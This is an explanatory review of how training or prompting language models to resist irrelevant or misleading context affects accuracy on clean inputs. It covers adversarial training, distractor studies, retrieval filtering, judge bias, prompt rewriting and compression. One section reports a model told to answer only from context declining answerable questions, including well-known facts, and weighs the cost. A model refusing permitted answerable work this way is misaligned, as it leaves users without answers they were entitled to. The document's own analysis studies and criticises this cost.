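When data is limited, training for robustness can also reduce accuracy on clean inputs, even if a perfect model exists and every training label is right. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a model that predicts a number from a weighted sum of three features.

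Suppose the true weights are 1, 0 and 2. The first training example has features (0, 0, 1), so its label is 2. Many sets of weights fit this example, and the training method returns the smallest, (0, 0, 2), in which only the first weight is wrong. A second example is then added, with features (1, 1, 0) and the correct label, 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are (0.5, 0.5, 2). The error in the first weight has halved, but the second weight, which was correct, is now off by 0.5.

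Whether this helps depends on how large each feature tends to be in clean inputs. If the features vary independently around zero, the average squared error is

clean error = s₁ × (error in weight 1)² + s₂ × (error in weight 2)²

where s₁ and s₂ are the average squares of the first two features. The third weight is right in both cases. If s₁ is 1 and s₂ is 5, clean error rises from 1 to 0.25 + 1.25 = 1.5. A third example that settled the remaining weights, such as (1, 0, 0) with label 1, would bring the error to zero.

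If this explanation is right, the drop in clean accuracy should shrink as training sets grow, and Raghunathan and colleagues found that it did on CIFAR-10. Tsipras and colleagues had found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few examples, mainly of digits, and reduced it only as the training set grew. The two findings may be compatible. Raghunathan and colleagues cite theoretical work by Min and colleagues in which the drop caused by making a model robust to a weak adversary first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to zero. If the adversary is strong enough to change the right answer, the drop remains however much data there is.

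Unlabelled data can also reduce the harm to clean accuracy. In robust self-training, the developer first trains an ordinary model and uses it to label a large set of new inputs, then trains a robust model on both these and the original examples. The added labels keep the robust model's clean answers close to those of the ordinary model. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in linear problems like the one above, given unlimited unlabelled inputs, the robust model's clean error is never higher than the ordinary model's. Training methods that keep a language model's answers close to its original clean answers use a similar idea.

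For neural networks, self-training reduced the loss of clean accuracy but did not eliminate it. Adding 500,000 unlabelled images raised the clean accuracy of TRADES on CIFAR-10 from 84.0% to 89.7% and its robust accuracy from 55.4% to 63.1%. An ordinary model scored 95.2% on clean images, or 96.4% with the same unlabelled images, so a gap of 5.5 to 6.7 points remained. Clean accuracy did not fall when the disturbance was a rotation or shift of the image. Training on the worst of ten such changes gave 95.0% clean accuracy, compared with 94.6% for ordinary training.

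### From pixels to prompts

Noise can alter the question in a prompt, corrupt the evidence, or add text beside them. The argument that robustness must reduce accuracy on clean inputs is strongest when noise alters the question.

Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, studied a simplified version of the transformer, the network design behind most language models. The prompt contains correct examples of a classification task, followed by a new item that an adversary has altered. Kumano proves that adversarial training can lower clean accuracy here even with unlimited data. The reason is that the best clean rule and the best robust rule weight the features differently. If the features are uncorrelated, the ideal weights are

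weight = mean / (variance + τ)

where τ is zero for the clean rule and grows with the adversary's strength.

Suppose one feature has mean 1 and variance 1 for the positive class, a second has mean 0.1 and variance 0.01, and both means change sign for the negative class. Each feature alone gives 84% accuracy. The clean rule gives the second feature ten times the weight of the first and is right 92% of the time. An adversary strong enough to make τ equal 1 can easily reverse the sign of the second feature, which lowers the clean rule's accuracy to about 1%. The robust rule gives the first feature five times the weight of the second. Its accuracy is 69% under attack and 85% on clean inputs, compared with 92% for the clean rule. If the two variances were equal, both rules would weight the features in the same proportion, and robustness would not reduce clean accuracy.

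The trade-off with clean accuracy can be smaller when an adversary alters the evidence in the prompt. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) tested small GPT-2-style transformers that had to infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt, some of which an adversary had altered. Training against altered labels caused a moderate trade-off, while training against altered features, or both, caused a very small one. These models learned only linear rules, so the result doesn't show how large the trade-off would be for a chatbot that reads documents.

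A sentence about Liz's peaches changes neither the question nor the evidence. Let Q be the question with any useful context, N the added noise and Y the right answer. If N has no bearing on the answer once Q is known, then

P(Y | Q, N) = P(Y | Q)

An ideal predictor would give the same answer with or without N, making it equally accurate on clean and noisy inputs. No predictor could do better on either, so in principle, robustness to this kind of noise need not reduce accuracy on clean inputs.

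However, a model receives Q and N as one piece of text and has to tell them apart. By analogy with Yang and colleagues' condition, robustness and accuracy do not conflict as long as no prompt could be both a clean version of one question and a noisy version of another with a different answer. If a prompt asks when an office opens and includes two undated notices with different times, either could be current, so even an ideal predictor has to guess.

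*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reports what may be an example of this. A model had to retrieve a numeric code from among 50 distracting sentences. Distractors with a different label, such as "backup code", left its accuracy at 100%. Accuracy fell to 67% when one distractor repeated the true sentence with a different number, and to 33% when two did. The paper attributes the drop to interference between similar sentences in the model's attention. But if nothing else marked the true sentence, guessing would give 50% and 33%, and 15 trials per condition are too few to distinguish the two explanations.

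Other losses are clearly larger than an ideal predictor's would be. Kukreja and colleagues put an irrelevant text before a question about a country and varied the text's topic. The text lowered the right answer's score whether it was about physics, another country's geography or a different fact about the same country. The physics text should have been easy to ignore. In *NanoKnow* (2026), the small language model nanochat answered questions with only a misleadingly similar passage in the prompt. Its accuracy was 3.2 points lower than with no passage on Natural Questions and 1.5 points lower on SQuAD, another reading dataset. Even when the prompt included the answer, going from one distractor to four lowered accuracy on Natural Questions from 44.7% to 37.8%.

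In a middle case, the model relies on a clue that is usually right. A search system tends to put the best passage first, so a model may learn to trust the first passage. That habit helps on clean inputs and fails when a noisy passage comes first, much like the weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' problem. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) argues more generally that methods that discourage shortcuts often lower accuracy on data like the training data. It proposes relying on features that cause the outcome, since these should stay predictive when conditions change. For a retrieved passage, the corresponding features would be its content and source, but those do not always determine whether it is relevant.

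### When useful passages look like noise

If relevance is uncertain, any rule that discards noise will sometimes discard evidence. *A Theory for Token-Level Harmonization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) describes the effect of retrieved text on each predicted token as a benefit minus a detriment. The same idea gives a simple rule for whole passages. Let q be the probability that a passage is useful, B the accuracy it adds if it is, and H the accuracy it removes if it is noise. Keeping the passage raises expected accuracy when q × B is greater than (1 − q) × H, which means when

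q > H / (B + H)

If a useful passage adds 45 points of accuracy and a noisy one removes 10, the best policy is to drop every passage with less than about an 18% chance of being useful. Some of the dropped passages will be useful, so a defence can lower accuracy on clean inputs even when it makes the best possible use of the available information. That loss is worth accepting because the same policy raises accuracy overall.

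How many documents to discard depends on the search system. In *A Unified Model and Document Representation for On-Device Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), accuracy with ColBERT, a strong neural search system, peaked at around three documents. With BM25, a weaker method based on matching keywords, accuracy kept improving up to five. According to the paper, a strong system has usually found the needed document already, so further documents add mostly noise, whereas a weak one may have ranked it fourth or fifth. A rule that kept only three documents would suit ColBERT but lower accuracy with BM25.

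The cost of a mistake multiplies when an answer needs several passages. Suppose a rule drops 5% of useful passages, and the model answers 85% of questions correctly with all the passages it needs and 40% when any of them is missing. If a question needs one passage, the clean cost is 5% of 45 points, or 2.3 points. If it needs three and the rule judges each independently, the chance that all three survive is 0.95³, or 85.7%. The model then lacks something it needs on 14.3% of questions, and the clean cost is 6.4 points. In general, for k passages and a drop rate m,

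clean cost = (1 − (1 − m)ᵏ) × (accuracy with the passages − accuracy without)

With ten passages, accuracy would fall by 18 points. A benchmark on which each question needs only one passage can therefore make a filter look much safer than it would be for a task that combines many. The filter's mistakes may not be independent, though. If it tends to drop all the passages for the same few questions, the loss with three passages could be as low as 2.3 points. A question with no passages loses no accuracy, because there is nothing to drop.

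If the rule adds 10 points of accuracy on noisy inputs, the break-even formula makes it worthwhile when more than 18% of inputs are noisy, assuming each question needs one passage. The threshold rises to 39% when each question needs three passages.

The 40% in this example assumes that the model can fall back on its parametric knowledge, but an instruction can prevent that. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) gave a model three true but off-topic passages and told it to answer only from the context. The model declined to answer in all 147 runs, although it was right 83.7% of the time with neither the context nor the instruction. If accuracy without the needed passages fell from 40% to zero in the example, the loss of clean accuracy would rise to 4.3 points for one passage and 12.1 for three.

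### Telling the sources of the cost apart

A loss of accuracy on clean inputs has three possible causes: unavoidable uncertainty about what is relevant, limited data or capacity, and damage done by the training procedure. A developer can tell them apart by changing one thing at a time.

Uncertainty about relevance affects only questions that come with context. A larger model or more training examples will reduce the resulting loss of accuracy until the model uses every clue in the prompt. The remaining loss can be reduced only by changing the prompt, for example by adding the passages' dates and sources. In the office example, a date on each notice would remove the uncertainty.

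If the loss of clean accuracy keeps shrinking with more examples or a larger model, limited data or capacity is the more likely cause. Capacity mattered in Yang and colleagues' results on handwritten digits. A small network's clean accuracy was 97.5% with the strongest TRADES setting they tried and 99.2% with ordinary training, while a larger network scored 99.6% with TRADES and 99.5% without it. In Kumano's theory, too, the simplified transformer needs a certain number of layers to represent the best robust rule, and more complex data require more layers.

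How much training damages a model depends on the procedure, even when the data and the model stay the same. Dropout on the house numbers and the smaller learning rate in *When Is Noise Response Universal?* are both examples. A developer can test whether the procedure caused the damage by repeating the fine-tuning with the noise removed from the examples. If clean accuracy falls just as far, learning to resist noise was not the cause. Accuracy losses on bare questions or unrelated tasks also point to the procedure, as with the forgetting that can follow supervised fine-tuning.

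## What do instructions and longer reasoning achieve, and what do they cost?

The easiest defence against noise is to add a sentence to the prompt telling the model to ignore it. But a developer usually doesn't know in advance which inputs are noisy, so they add the sentence to clean questions too, which can change the model's answers to them.

### Telling a model to ignore irrelevant details

GSM-IC, the set of arithmetic problems with one irrelevant sentence each, provided an early test of this defence. Shi and colleagues started from 100 school problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve without the irrelevant sentence. They built the irrelevant sentences from templates, varying the topic, the person and the number. In a problem about tickets for fairground rides, the extra sentence might give the distance someone rides to the bus station, or someone's shoe size.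 The person could be a relative of the child in the problem or a stranger, and the number could be similar in size to those in the problem or more than ten times larger or smaller. They checked by hand that no sentence changed the answer, then tested the methods on a sample of 4,000 of the resulting 58,052 problems.

The experiments used two OpenAI models that are now very old, code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. With one worked example in the prompt, code-davinci-002 solved 95% of the problems without the extra sentence and 72.4% with it. Its accuracy was 63.1% when the extra sentence was on the problem's topic and 80.7% when it was off topic. In one problem, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap every two months, and the extra sentence mentions that her neighbour buys shampoo every ten months. The correct cost of a year's soap is $48, but one of the model's solutions had Maria buying soap every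 ten months and arrived at $960.

The table compares three defences for this model: the instruction to ignore irrelevant information, a distractor in the worked example, and a majority vote. For the vote, the model writes 20 solutions with some randomness, and the most common answer becomes the final one. "Clean" here means the problem without supporting documents.

| Defence | Noisy accuracy | Clean accuracy, same 100 problems | Clean accuracy, GSM8K | Clean accuracy, SVAMP |
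|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 95.0% | 60.3% | 77.6% |
| Instruction | 77.8% | not reported | 58.8% | 78.7% |
| Distractor in the worked example | 76.8% | not reported | 59.3% | 79.1% |
| Both of these | 78.1% | not reported | 59.3% | 79.1% |
| Vote over 20 solutions | 88.1% | 96.0% | not reported | not reported |

GSM8K is the larger set of school problems from which the 100 came, and SVAMP is another arithmetic test. Shi and colleagues concluded that neither the instruction nor the altered example lowered clean accuracy. Their figures rule out a large loss but not a small one. The instruction lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on GSM8K and raised it by 1.1 on SVAMP. If it changed the correctness of 10% of the answers on the 1,000 GSM8K problems, the margin of error on the 1.5-point loss would be about 2 points either way. The instruction is worthwhile when more than 22% of inputs are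 noisy if the true loss is 1.5 points, and always worthwhile if there is no loss.

Voting raised accuracy on both clean and noisy inputs. The improvement was largest for a prompt that had no worked example and only asked the model to think step by step. With that prompt, accuracy rose from 44% to 76% on clean inputs and from 29.0% to 64.3% on noisy ones. Voting takes more computation because the model generates 20 solutions instead of one.

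None of these defences made the model dependable. Shi and colleagues also tested each of the 100 problems with about 40 distractors, one at a time, and counted the problems the model solved every time. It solved 6% with no defence, 15% with the instruction, 30% with voting, and 45% with voting plus least-to-most prompting, in which the model first breaks the problem into smaller questions.

A prompt that works better on clean questions can be less robust to noise. Replacing the single worked example with four, some of them longer, raised accuracy on clean GSM8K questions from 60.3% to 66.3%. On noisy problems that needed more than two steps, accuracy fell slightly, from 70.8% to 69.4%. When both prompts included the instruction, it fell from 76.0% to 70.6%.

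The gains were also smaller on more natural text. On questions about American football reports, which contain many facts irrelevant to any one question, the instruction added 1.0 to 2.6 points across the two models and two prompting methods.

### Rewriting the question first

Later models lose less accuracy to this kind of noise. In *Robustness of Prompting*, Mu, Chu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o insert plausible but irrelevant details into questions. For example, a problem about two people's ages gained a sentence about one of them buying a $45 clock. Their defence has the model rewrite the question before answering it. GPT-4o writes the instruction for this step, using pairs of noisy and original questions to work out how to turn the noisy version back into the original. For irrelevant details, the instruction was to remove anything that doesn't affect the required calculation. The model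 then answers the shortened question, guided by a second instruction also written by GPT-4o.

These are the results on AQUA, a test of 254 multiple-choice mathematics questions:

| Model | Clean, no defence | Noisy, no defence | Noisy, with rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74.0% | 57.1% | 62.2% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 70.9% | 78.0% |
| o1-mini | 83.5% | 80.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 85.4% | 80.7% | 81.5% |

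Noise lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy by 16.9 points but o1-mini's by only 2.8. The defence therefore had little accuracy to recover on o1-mini, and it changed accuracy by less than a point on both o1-mini and o3-mini.

Across six arithmetic tests, irrelevant details lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's average accuracy from 84.3% to 58.9%, and rewriting raised it to 74.0%, a gain of 15.1 points. Mu and colleagues report a 16.1% improvement, which matches the difference between their method and the average of the four alternatives they tested, one of which was using no defence.

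The defence was not tested on clean questions, so its effect on accuracy there is unknown. One result suggests that it may lower it. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the added details lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy only slightly, from 77.6% to 74.8%, but rewriting then lowered it further, to 70.8%. Rewriting can discard or distort useful information, and when the noise is mild, there is little gain to offset that loss.

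An unsuitable prompt can lower accuracy many times more than irrelevant details in the question do. Mu and colleagues also tested APE, a method that generates an instruction automatically without rewriting the question. On the noisy AQUA questions, APE's instruction lowered o1-mini's accuracy from 80.7% to 48.0% and o3-mini's from 80.7% to 50.8%. The cause of these losses is unclear.

Rewriting used 1,474 tokens per question on the noisy AQUA test, compared with 848 for GPT-3.5 Turbo without a defence. Nearly half of those tokens were used to write the two instructions, which a developer does only once. Excluding them, each question took about 806 tokens, slightly fewer than with no defence, because the model gave shorter answers to the shortened questions. Over long use, the main drawback would be delay, since the model must rewrite each question before answering it.

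### Worked examples that contain noise

A prompt can demonstrate how to handle noise, rather than describe it, by including worked examples that contain distractors and solutions that ignore them. One such example did not clearly reduce code-davinci-002's accuracy on clean problems, but giving many examples to a weaker model can greatly reduce that model's accuracy.

Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, put 16 worked examples in the prompt and added irrelevant numbers to some of them, such as the weight of the marbles in a problem about how many there are, while keeping the solutions correct. The problems came from PROBLEMATHIC, whose "simple" and "complex" parts differ in difficulty and each have clean and noisy versions. They changed the examples but not the test questions, so the scores appear to be clean accuracy.

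| Model | Difficulty | No noisy examples | Half noisy | All noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Simple | 79.0% | 77.9% | 69.6% |
| Llama-2-7B | Complex | 50.5% | 45.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama-2-13B | Simple | 77.4% | 77.1% | 78.9% |
| Llama-2-13B | Complex | 55.9% | 56.0% | 56.1% |
| Llama-2-70B | Simple | 73.5% | 73.5% | 67.1% |
| Llama-2-70B | Complex | 53.4% | 53.5% | 55.9% |

The smallest model lost 22.3 points on complex problems when every example was noisy, but only 5.4 points when half were. Larger models did better, but not consistently. On simple problems, the largest model lost 6.4 points while the middle one lost nothing.

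Llama 2 dates from 2023, and accuracy changed less for newer models in the same study. On the hard part of ProverQA, a test of logical deduction, Qiu and colleagues added irrelevant facts to all eight examples and shuffled their premises. Accuracy fell from 57.8% to 51.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 87.1% to 86.6% for Qwen3.5-27B.

Qiu and colleagues tested a different kind of change, in film reviews that a model had to label positive or negative. They altered the wording so that the meaning changed, for example from "I can say" that a film is wonderful to "I can't say" that it is, and updated the label to match. Because this changes the question itself, the results are only a rough guide to the effect of distractors. Altering all 32 examples in the prompt caused a severe trade-off in one model and none in another. Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 48.0% to 88.7% on altered reviews but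 fell from 100% to 56.9% on ordinary ones, apparently because it had learned to expect a reversal everywhere. Qwen2.5-32B rose from 37.3% to 99.2% on altered reviews and stayed at 100% on ordinary ones. The smallest Gemma 4 model got worse on both.

### Warnings and self-critique for model judges

Developers also use language models as judges that compare two answers and choose the better one. For a judge, noise includes anything that makes an answer look good without making it correct. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven kinds of this noise, with 500 cases each. To test "authority bias", the researchers had a model add invented citations to the wrong answer and rewrite the right one in plain or hesitant language. One wrong answer cited a 2021 paper to support the claim that phones die if they charge past 100%.

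The study compared two defences. The first is a warning in the prompt that describes the bias before the judge decides. The second is self-critique, in which the judge gives a verdict, examines it for bias and then decides again.

| Judge | No defence | Warning | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

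Without a defence, Gemma 4 did about as well as chance. The warning helped every judge more than self-critique did. It corrected 62 of Claude Opus 4.6's 106 mistakes, while self-critique corrected 28. In one case where self-critique failed, the judge correctly noted that Andrew Wakefield's paper on vaccines and autism, which one answer cited, was fraudulent. It still found no bias in its verdict, because the answer that relied on the paper addressed the question more directly.

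With the warning, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 394 right judgments to 453, a net gain of 59. Since the warning corrected 62 judgments, it must also have caused three new mistakes. Self-critique caused none, because its net gain of 28 equals the number of judgments it corrected.

This test cannot measure any loss of accuracy on clean inputs, because the citations always accompany the wrong answer. A judge that rejected every answer with a citation would score 100%, but it would fail in ordinary use whenever the better answer cited a real source. Measuring that loss would require pairs with no citations and pairs in which the right answer has them, and Yin and colleagues tested neither.

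Even on tests that favour suspicion, a warning lowered the score in 7 of the 21 combinations of three judges and seven biases, though by at most 1.8 points. Self-critique lowered it in one. A developer also has to know which bias to name. On the authority test, Claude Opus 4.6 had an accuracy of 80.8% when the critique prompt mentioned only "any systematic bias", compared with 84.4% when it named the bias. On a test of the preference for long answers, accuracy was 94.0% with no defence, 94.8% with a general critique and 98.6% with a specific one.

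A warning adds a paragraph to the prompt. Self-critique replaces one model call with three that must run one after another, and the critique includes step-by-step reasoning.

### The cost of "answer only from the context"

Many retrieval systems use a stricter instruction to rely on the documents and decline if they don't contain the answer. *In RAG We Trust?* shows that this can have drawbacks. It tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on questions about well-known facts, with three retrieved passages in each prompt. The instruction was to answer "based ONLY on the provided context" and otherwise to reply "Not enough information".

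| What the model received | Correct | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered retrieved passages, strict instruction | 77.6% | 12.2% |
| Three off-topic passages, strict instruction | 0% | 100% |
| No passages, told to use its own knowledge | 83.7% | 0% |

Each row covers 147 runs of only 37 different questions, so the percentages are less certain than the number of runs suggests. The model did about six points worse with the retrieved passages than without them. When asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, it answered "San Francisco 49ers" without passages and "Not enough information" with them, because the search had missed the relevant text.

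These figures don't isolate the instruction's effect, since the runs without passages needed a different instruction. The six points may come partly from the strict wording and partly from the passages. Testing the same passages with an instruction that lets the model fall back on its own knowledge could separate the two effects.

Whether a refusal is a loss depends on how bad a wrong answer would be. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −w. If the model would be right with probability a when answering from memory, refusing is better when

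w > a / (1 − a)

For the well-known facts in this experiment, a is 0.837, so refusing is better only if a wrong answer does more than five times as much harm as a right answer does good. For questions about a company's private records, a might be 0.05, and refusing is then better unless wrong answers are almost harmless. The strict instruction therefore suits questions that the model couldn't answer without documents. For common knowledge, it makes accuracy depend on the search system. If the search found nothing useful for one question in ten, the instruction would lower accuracy by about 8 points.

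### Does longer reasoning help?

A developer can also leave the instruction unchanged and have the model do more work on each answer, producing either several separate solutions, as in voting, or one longer chain of reasoning.

Voting removes mistakes that vary from one solution to the next. If there are only two plausible answers and each solution has a 60% chance of reaching the right one, a vote over 20 solutions, with ties broken at random, is right about 81% of the time. If each solution has only a 40% chance, the vote is right about 19% of the time. So voting helps when the right answer is already the most common one, and hurts when a distractor has made a wrong answer more common. This fits the results on GSM-IC. At least one of code-davinci-002's 20 solutions was right for 99.7% of the noisy problems, but the most common answer was right for only 88.1%.

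The evidence on longer chains of reasoning conflicts. Zhang and colleagues tested several levels of reasoning effort on MMLU-Pro questions with gibberish in the prompt. Higher effort reduced instability (the average size of the change in accuracy per question) but did not eliminate it. Longer reasoning may also have helped on AQUA, where o1-mini and o3-mini, which reason at length before answering, lost less accuracy to irrelevant details than GPT-4o did. Those models differ in other ways too, so the comparison is weak evidence about reasoning itself.

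Lee and colleagues report that accuracy on NoisyBench falls as reasoning gets longer when the distractors resemble the question. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that, on simple counting questions with distractors, the Claude models of the time became less accurate as they reasoned for longer, while OpenAI's o-series models were less affected by the distractors.

Such results may occur because longer reasoning is a symptom of difficulty. If a model writes more when it is struggling, its longest answers will be the least accurate even if the length does no harm. Noise can create the same pattern by making a question harder. The token counts that Mu and colleagues published show how this could happen. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers to AQUA questions averaged 727 tokens when the questions contained irrelevant details, compared with 476 to 496 when they contained misspellings or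 other disturbances of the wording. After the model had rewritten the questions to remove the irrelevant details, its answers averaged 438 tokens and its accuracy rose from 57.1% to 62.2%. Removing those details could account for both changes, so these figures don't show that a limit on length would have had the same effect.

Difficulty can't explain everything, however, because longer reasoning also had effects when the questions stayed the same. It helped when Zhang and colleagues varied the reasoning effort, and it hurt some models when *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* varied the amount of reasoning allowed.

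The kind of noise may explain the difference. Gibberish contains nothing that a model could use in a calculation, and many of the errors it caused in Zhang and colleagues' tests were arithmetic slips, which more careful work can catch. A distractor about the neighbour's shampoo contains a number and a time interval, and a longer solution gives the model more chances to use them.

An experiment by Mu and colleagues supports this explanation. They gave GPT-3.5 Turbo the same arithmetic questions with five kinds of disturbance, with and without worked examples that showed each step of the reasoning:

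| Disturbance | Plain prompt | With step-by-step examples | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words replaced by others that sound alike | 72.2% | 79.0% | +6.8 |
| Characters replaced by similar-looking ones | 76.0% | 80.8% | +4.8 |
| Letters scrambled or changed | 77.5% | 80.2% | +2.7 |
| Neighbouring words reordered | 78.4% | 79.9% | +1.5 |
| Irrelevant details added | 58.9% | 58.4% | −0.5 |

The step-by-step examples helped with every disturbance except the irrelevant details. The underlying questions and the model were the same in every row, so harder questions can't explain the difference. But the examples changed how the model reasoned more than how long it reasoned. On the AQUA questions with irrelevant details, they shortened its answers from 727 to 462 tokens, and accuracy fell from 57.1% to 50.0%.

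The studies therefore probably conflict partly because they used different kinds of noise, though they also used different models and tasks. An experiment could settle this by giving one model the same questions in three forms (clean, with gibberish and with hard distractors) at every level of reasoning effort. The clean form is needed because extra reasoning often raises clean accuracy too, so the gap between clean and noisy accuracy can widen even when both improve.

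Longer reasoning also takes more time. A model produces tokens one after another, so a chain of reasoning four times as long takes roughly four times as long to write. The 20 solutions for a vote use about 20 times as many output tokens as one solution, but the model can write them in parallel, so the user may wait little longer than for a single answer. An instruction to ignore irrelevant information adds about a dozen tokens to the prompt and almost no delay. On GSM-IC, the instruction raised code-davinci-002's accuracy on noisy problems by 5.4 points, about a third of the 15.7-point gain from voting.

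## Can noise be removed before or inside the model without retraining it?

An instruction to ignore irrelevant text leaves that text in the prompt, where it can still affect the answer. A developer can also delete the noise before the model answers, or change the model's computation so that the noise affects the answer less. Neither approach changes the model's weights, but either can remove useful information along with the noise.

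### Letting the model rewrite its prompt

Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023), in *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, had a model clean up its own prompt in two steps:

1. The model reads the whole prompt and copies out only the useful, unbiased part, with the question stated separately.
2. The model answers from this rewritten version, without seeing the original.

*A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) explains that the method works through prompting and does not alter the model's attention layers, so the name can mislead.

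One test used trivia questions accompanied by a user's hesitant opinion. When a user asked which American actor plays in the band Dogstar and suggested Johnny Depp, LLaMA-2-70B-chat agreed. When it rewrote the prompt first, it left out the suggestion and correctly named Keanu Reeves. The test had 200 prompts, with these results:

| What the model answered from | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question with an opinion | 62.8% |
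| The same, plus a request to answer in an unbiased way | 71.7% |
| The rewrite together with the original prompt | 74.5% |
| The rewrite alone (System 2 Attention) | 80.3% |
| Question without an opinion, no defence | 82.0% |

Keeping the original prompt next to the rewrite protects against the rewrite deleting something needed, but it reduced the gain by a third because the opinion was back in the model's input. On GSM-IC, the arithmetic problems with an irrelevant sentence, rewriting raised accuracy from 51.7% to 61.3% when the sentence was on the problem's topic. Instructing this model to ignore irrelevant sentences brought no consistent improvement.

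The small gap between 80.3% and 82.0% shows only that rewriting removed most of the harm from the opinions. Any loss of accuracy on clean inputs depends on how accurate the rewrite is when the prompt contains no opinion.

Other results from the same study suggest that rewriting may remove good hints as well as bad ones. When users suggested the right answer, the undefended model's accuracy rose above 82%. With the request to be unbiased, the model still scored 92% when the suggestion was right, but only 38% when it was wrong. Rewriting kept accuracy near 82% in both cases. Removing hints makes sense when an unsure user is guessing, but it discards useful information when the user knows the answer.

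Rewriting also changed the model's output on clean prompts. When the model commented on an argument, GPT-4 rated its comments as more neutral with the rewrite, even when the user had expressed no opinion. Ratings of overall quality hardly differed. Weston and Sukhbaatar also noticed that weaker models made copying errors, such as cutting off the end of a long poem, but did not measure how often. Any such error would lower accuracy on clean inputs. Copying a long context also adds delay.

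### Compressing retrieved documents with a second model

A small model can delete the noise with less compute. Kim (2025), in *Noise-Robust Abstractive Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, trained compressors called ACoRN that summarise five retrieved documents in about 5% to 7% of their original length. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with its weights unchanged, then answers from the summary.

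To make training examples, Kim identified the documents that contained the answer. If a question had at least two such documents, Kim sometimes falsified one by replacing the answer with a wrong name. GPT-3.5-turbo then wrote a summary using only the documents that still contained the right answer. The compressor, a version of Google's T5 model, learned to produce that summary from the full set, including the irrelevant and falsified documents.

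Kim compared this compressor with one trained on the original search results, without the added falsehoods. The table gives the share of Llama's answers that exactly matched the reference answer. In the first column of results, the input is clean and helpful context remains.

| Test | Compressor's training | One document with the answer | Plus an irrelevant document | Plus a false document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
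| Natural Questions | Added noise | 51.9% | 50.1% | 49.1% |
| Natural Questions | Original documents | 51.7% | 49.8% | 47.7% |
| TriviaQA | Added noise | 74.7% | 73.0% | 70.2% |
| TriviaQA | Original documents | 74.9% | 71.9% | 68.8% |
| PopQA | Added noise | 66.3% | 58.8% | 54.0% |
| PopQA | Original documents | 64.4% | 58.6% | 53.8% |

Training the compressor on added noise did not noticeably reduce accuracy on clean inputs, which changed by −0.2 to +1.9 points. The largest change amounts to eight questions out of 413. Accuracy on noisy inputs improved by only 0.2 to 1.4 points. The noise-trained compressor was still far from robust, since a single irrelevant document lowered accuracy on PopQA by 7.5 points.

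Kim's results also show that a smaller drop in accuracy doesn't always mean higher accuracy on noisy inputs. When Kim added false documents to the ordinary TriviaQA search results, accuracy fell by 0.9 points with the noise-trained compressor (from 58.2% to 57.3%) and by 1.2 points with the other compressor (from 58.6% to 57.4%). The noise-trained compressor's drop was smaller only because it started lower. On PopQA, it scored higher than the other compressor both with and without the added false documents.

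These comparisons are between two compressors, so they don't show how much compression itself lowers accuracy. The loss could be large, because when at least one document contained the answer, the answer's exact words survived in only 64% to 76% of ACoRN's summaries. Accuracy probably falls by less than those figures suggest, since some documents mention the answer without supporting it, and Llama can answer some questions from its parametric knowledge. Kim also reports more exact matches with ACoRN's summaries than with all five documents uncompressed, on all three tests, so removing noise from ordinary search results seems to have helped more than losing evidence hurt. The lost evidence would matter more if a search system returned mostly good documents, because there would be less noise to remove.

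Compression shortens the prompt, which speeds up the answering model. The times Kim reports cover only that model, not the compressor.

### How a word in the context reaches the answer

Rewriting and compression require deciding what is relevant before the model answers. Another approach leaves the prompt unchanged and blocks the effect of noise inside the model.

For each token in the prompt, a language model keeps a long list of numbers, which its layers update in turn. The list at the last token determines the next word. Attention heads move information between these lists, and Llama-3.1-8B has 32 of them in each of its 32 layers. When a head updates the last token, it gives every token so far a weight. The weights sum to 1, and the head adds this to the last token's list:

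head output = a₁ × v₁ + a₂ × v₂ + … + aₙ × vₙ

Here aᵢ is the weight on token i, and vᵢ is the information the head takes from it. If a head puts most of its weight on "Tokyo" and passes on the identity of that word, the model becomes more likely to output "Tokyo".

Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Llama See, Llama Do*, tested GPT-2 XL and four Llama models and found that almost any token scores higher once it has appeared in the context, even a random word such as "Promotion". They call this contextual entrainment. False statements produced a stronger effect than true ones. The repeated word typically became 10 to 100 times more probable, but its probability started between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, so it usually remained an unlikely answer.

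To find the heads responsible, Niu and colleagues attached an adjustable on-off switch to each of Llama-3.1-8B's 1,024 heads. They tuned the switches to widen the score gap between the right answer and the distracting word while turning off as few heads as possible. For questions about capital cities, this method selected 36 heads. With a distractor in the prompt, turning those heads off widened the gap from 7.7 to 13.2 and lowered the distracting word's average rank among all possible next tokens from about 38th to about 1,290th.

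This corrected few if any answers, because hardly any were wrong. On average, the right capital already ranked first, with or without the distractor and with or without the heads. The experiment shows that a few heads do much of the copying, and Niu and colleagues do not present it as a defence.

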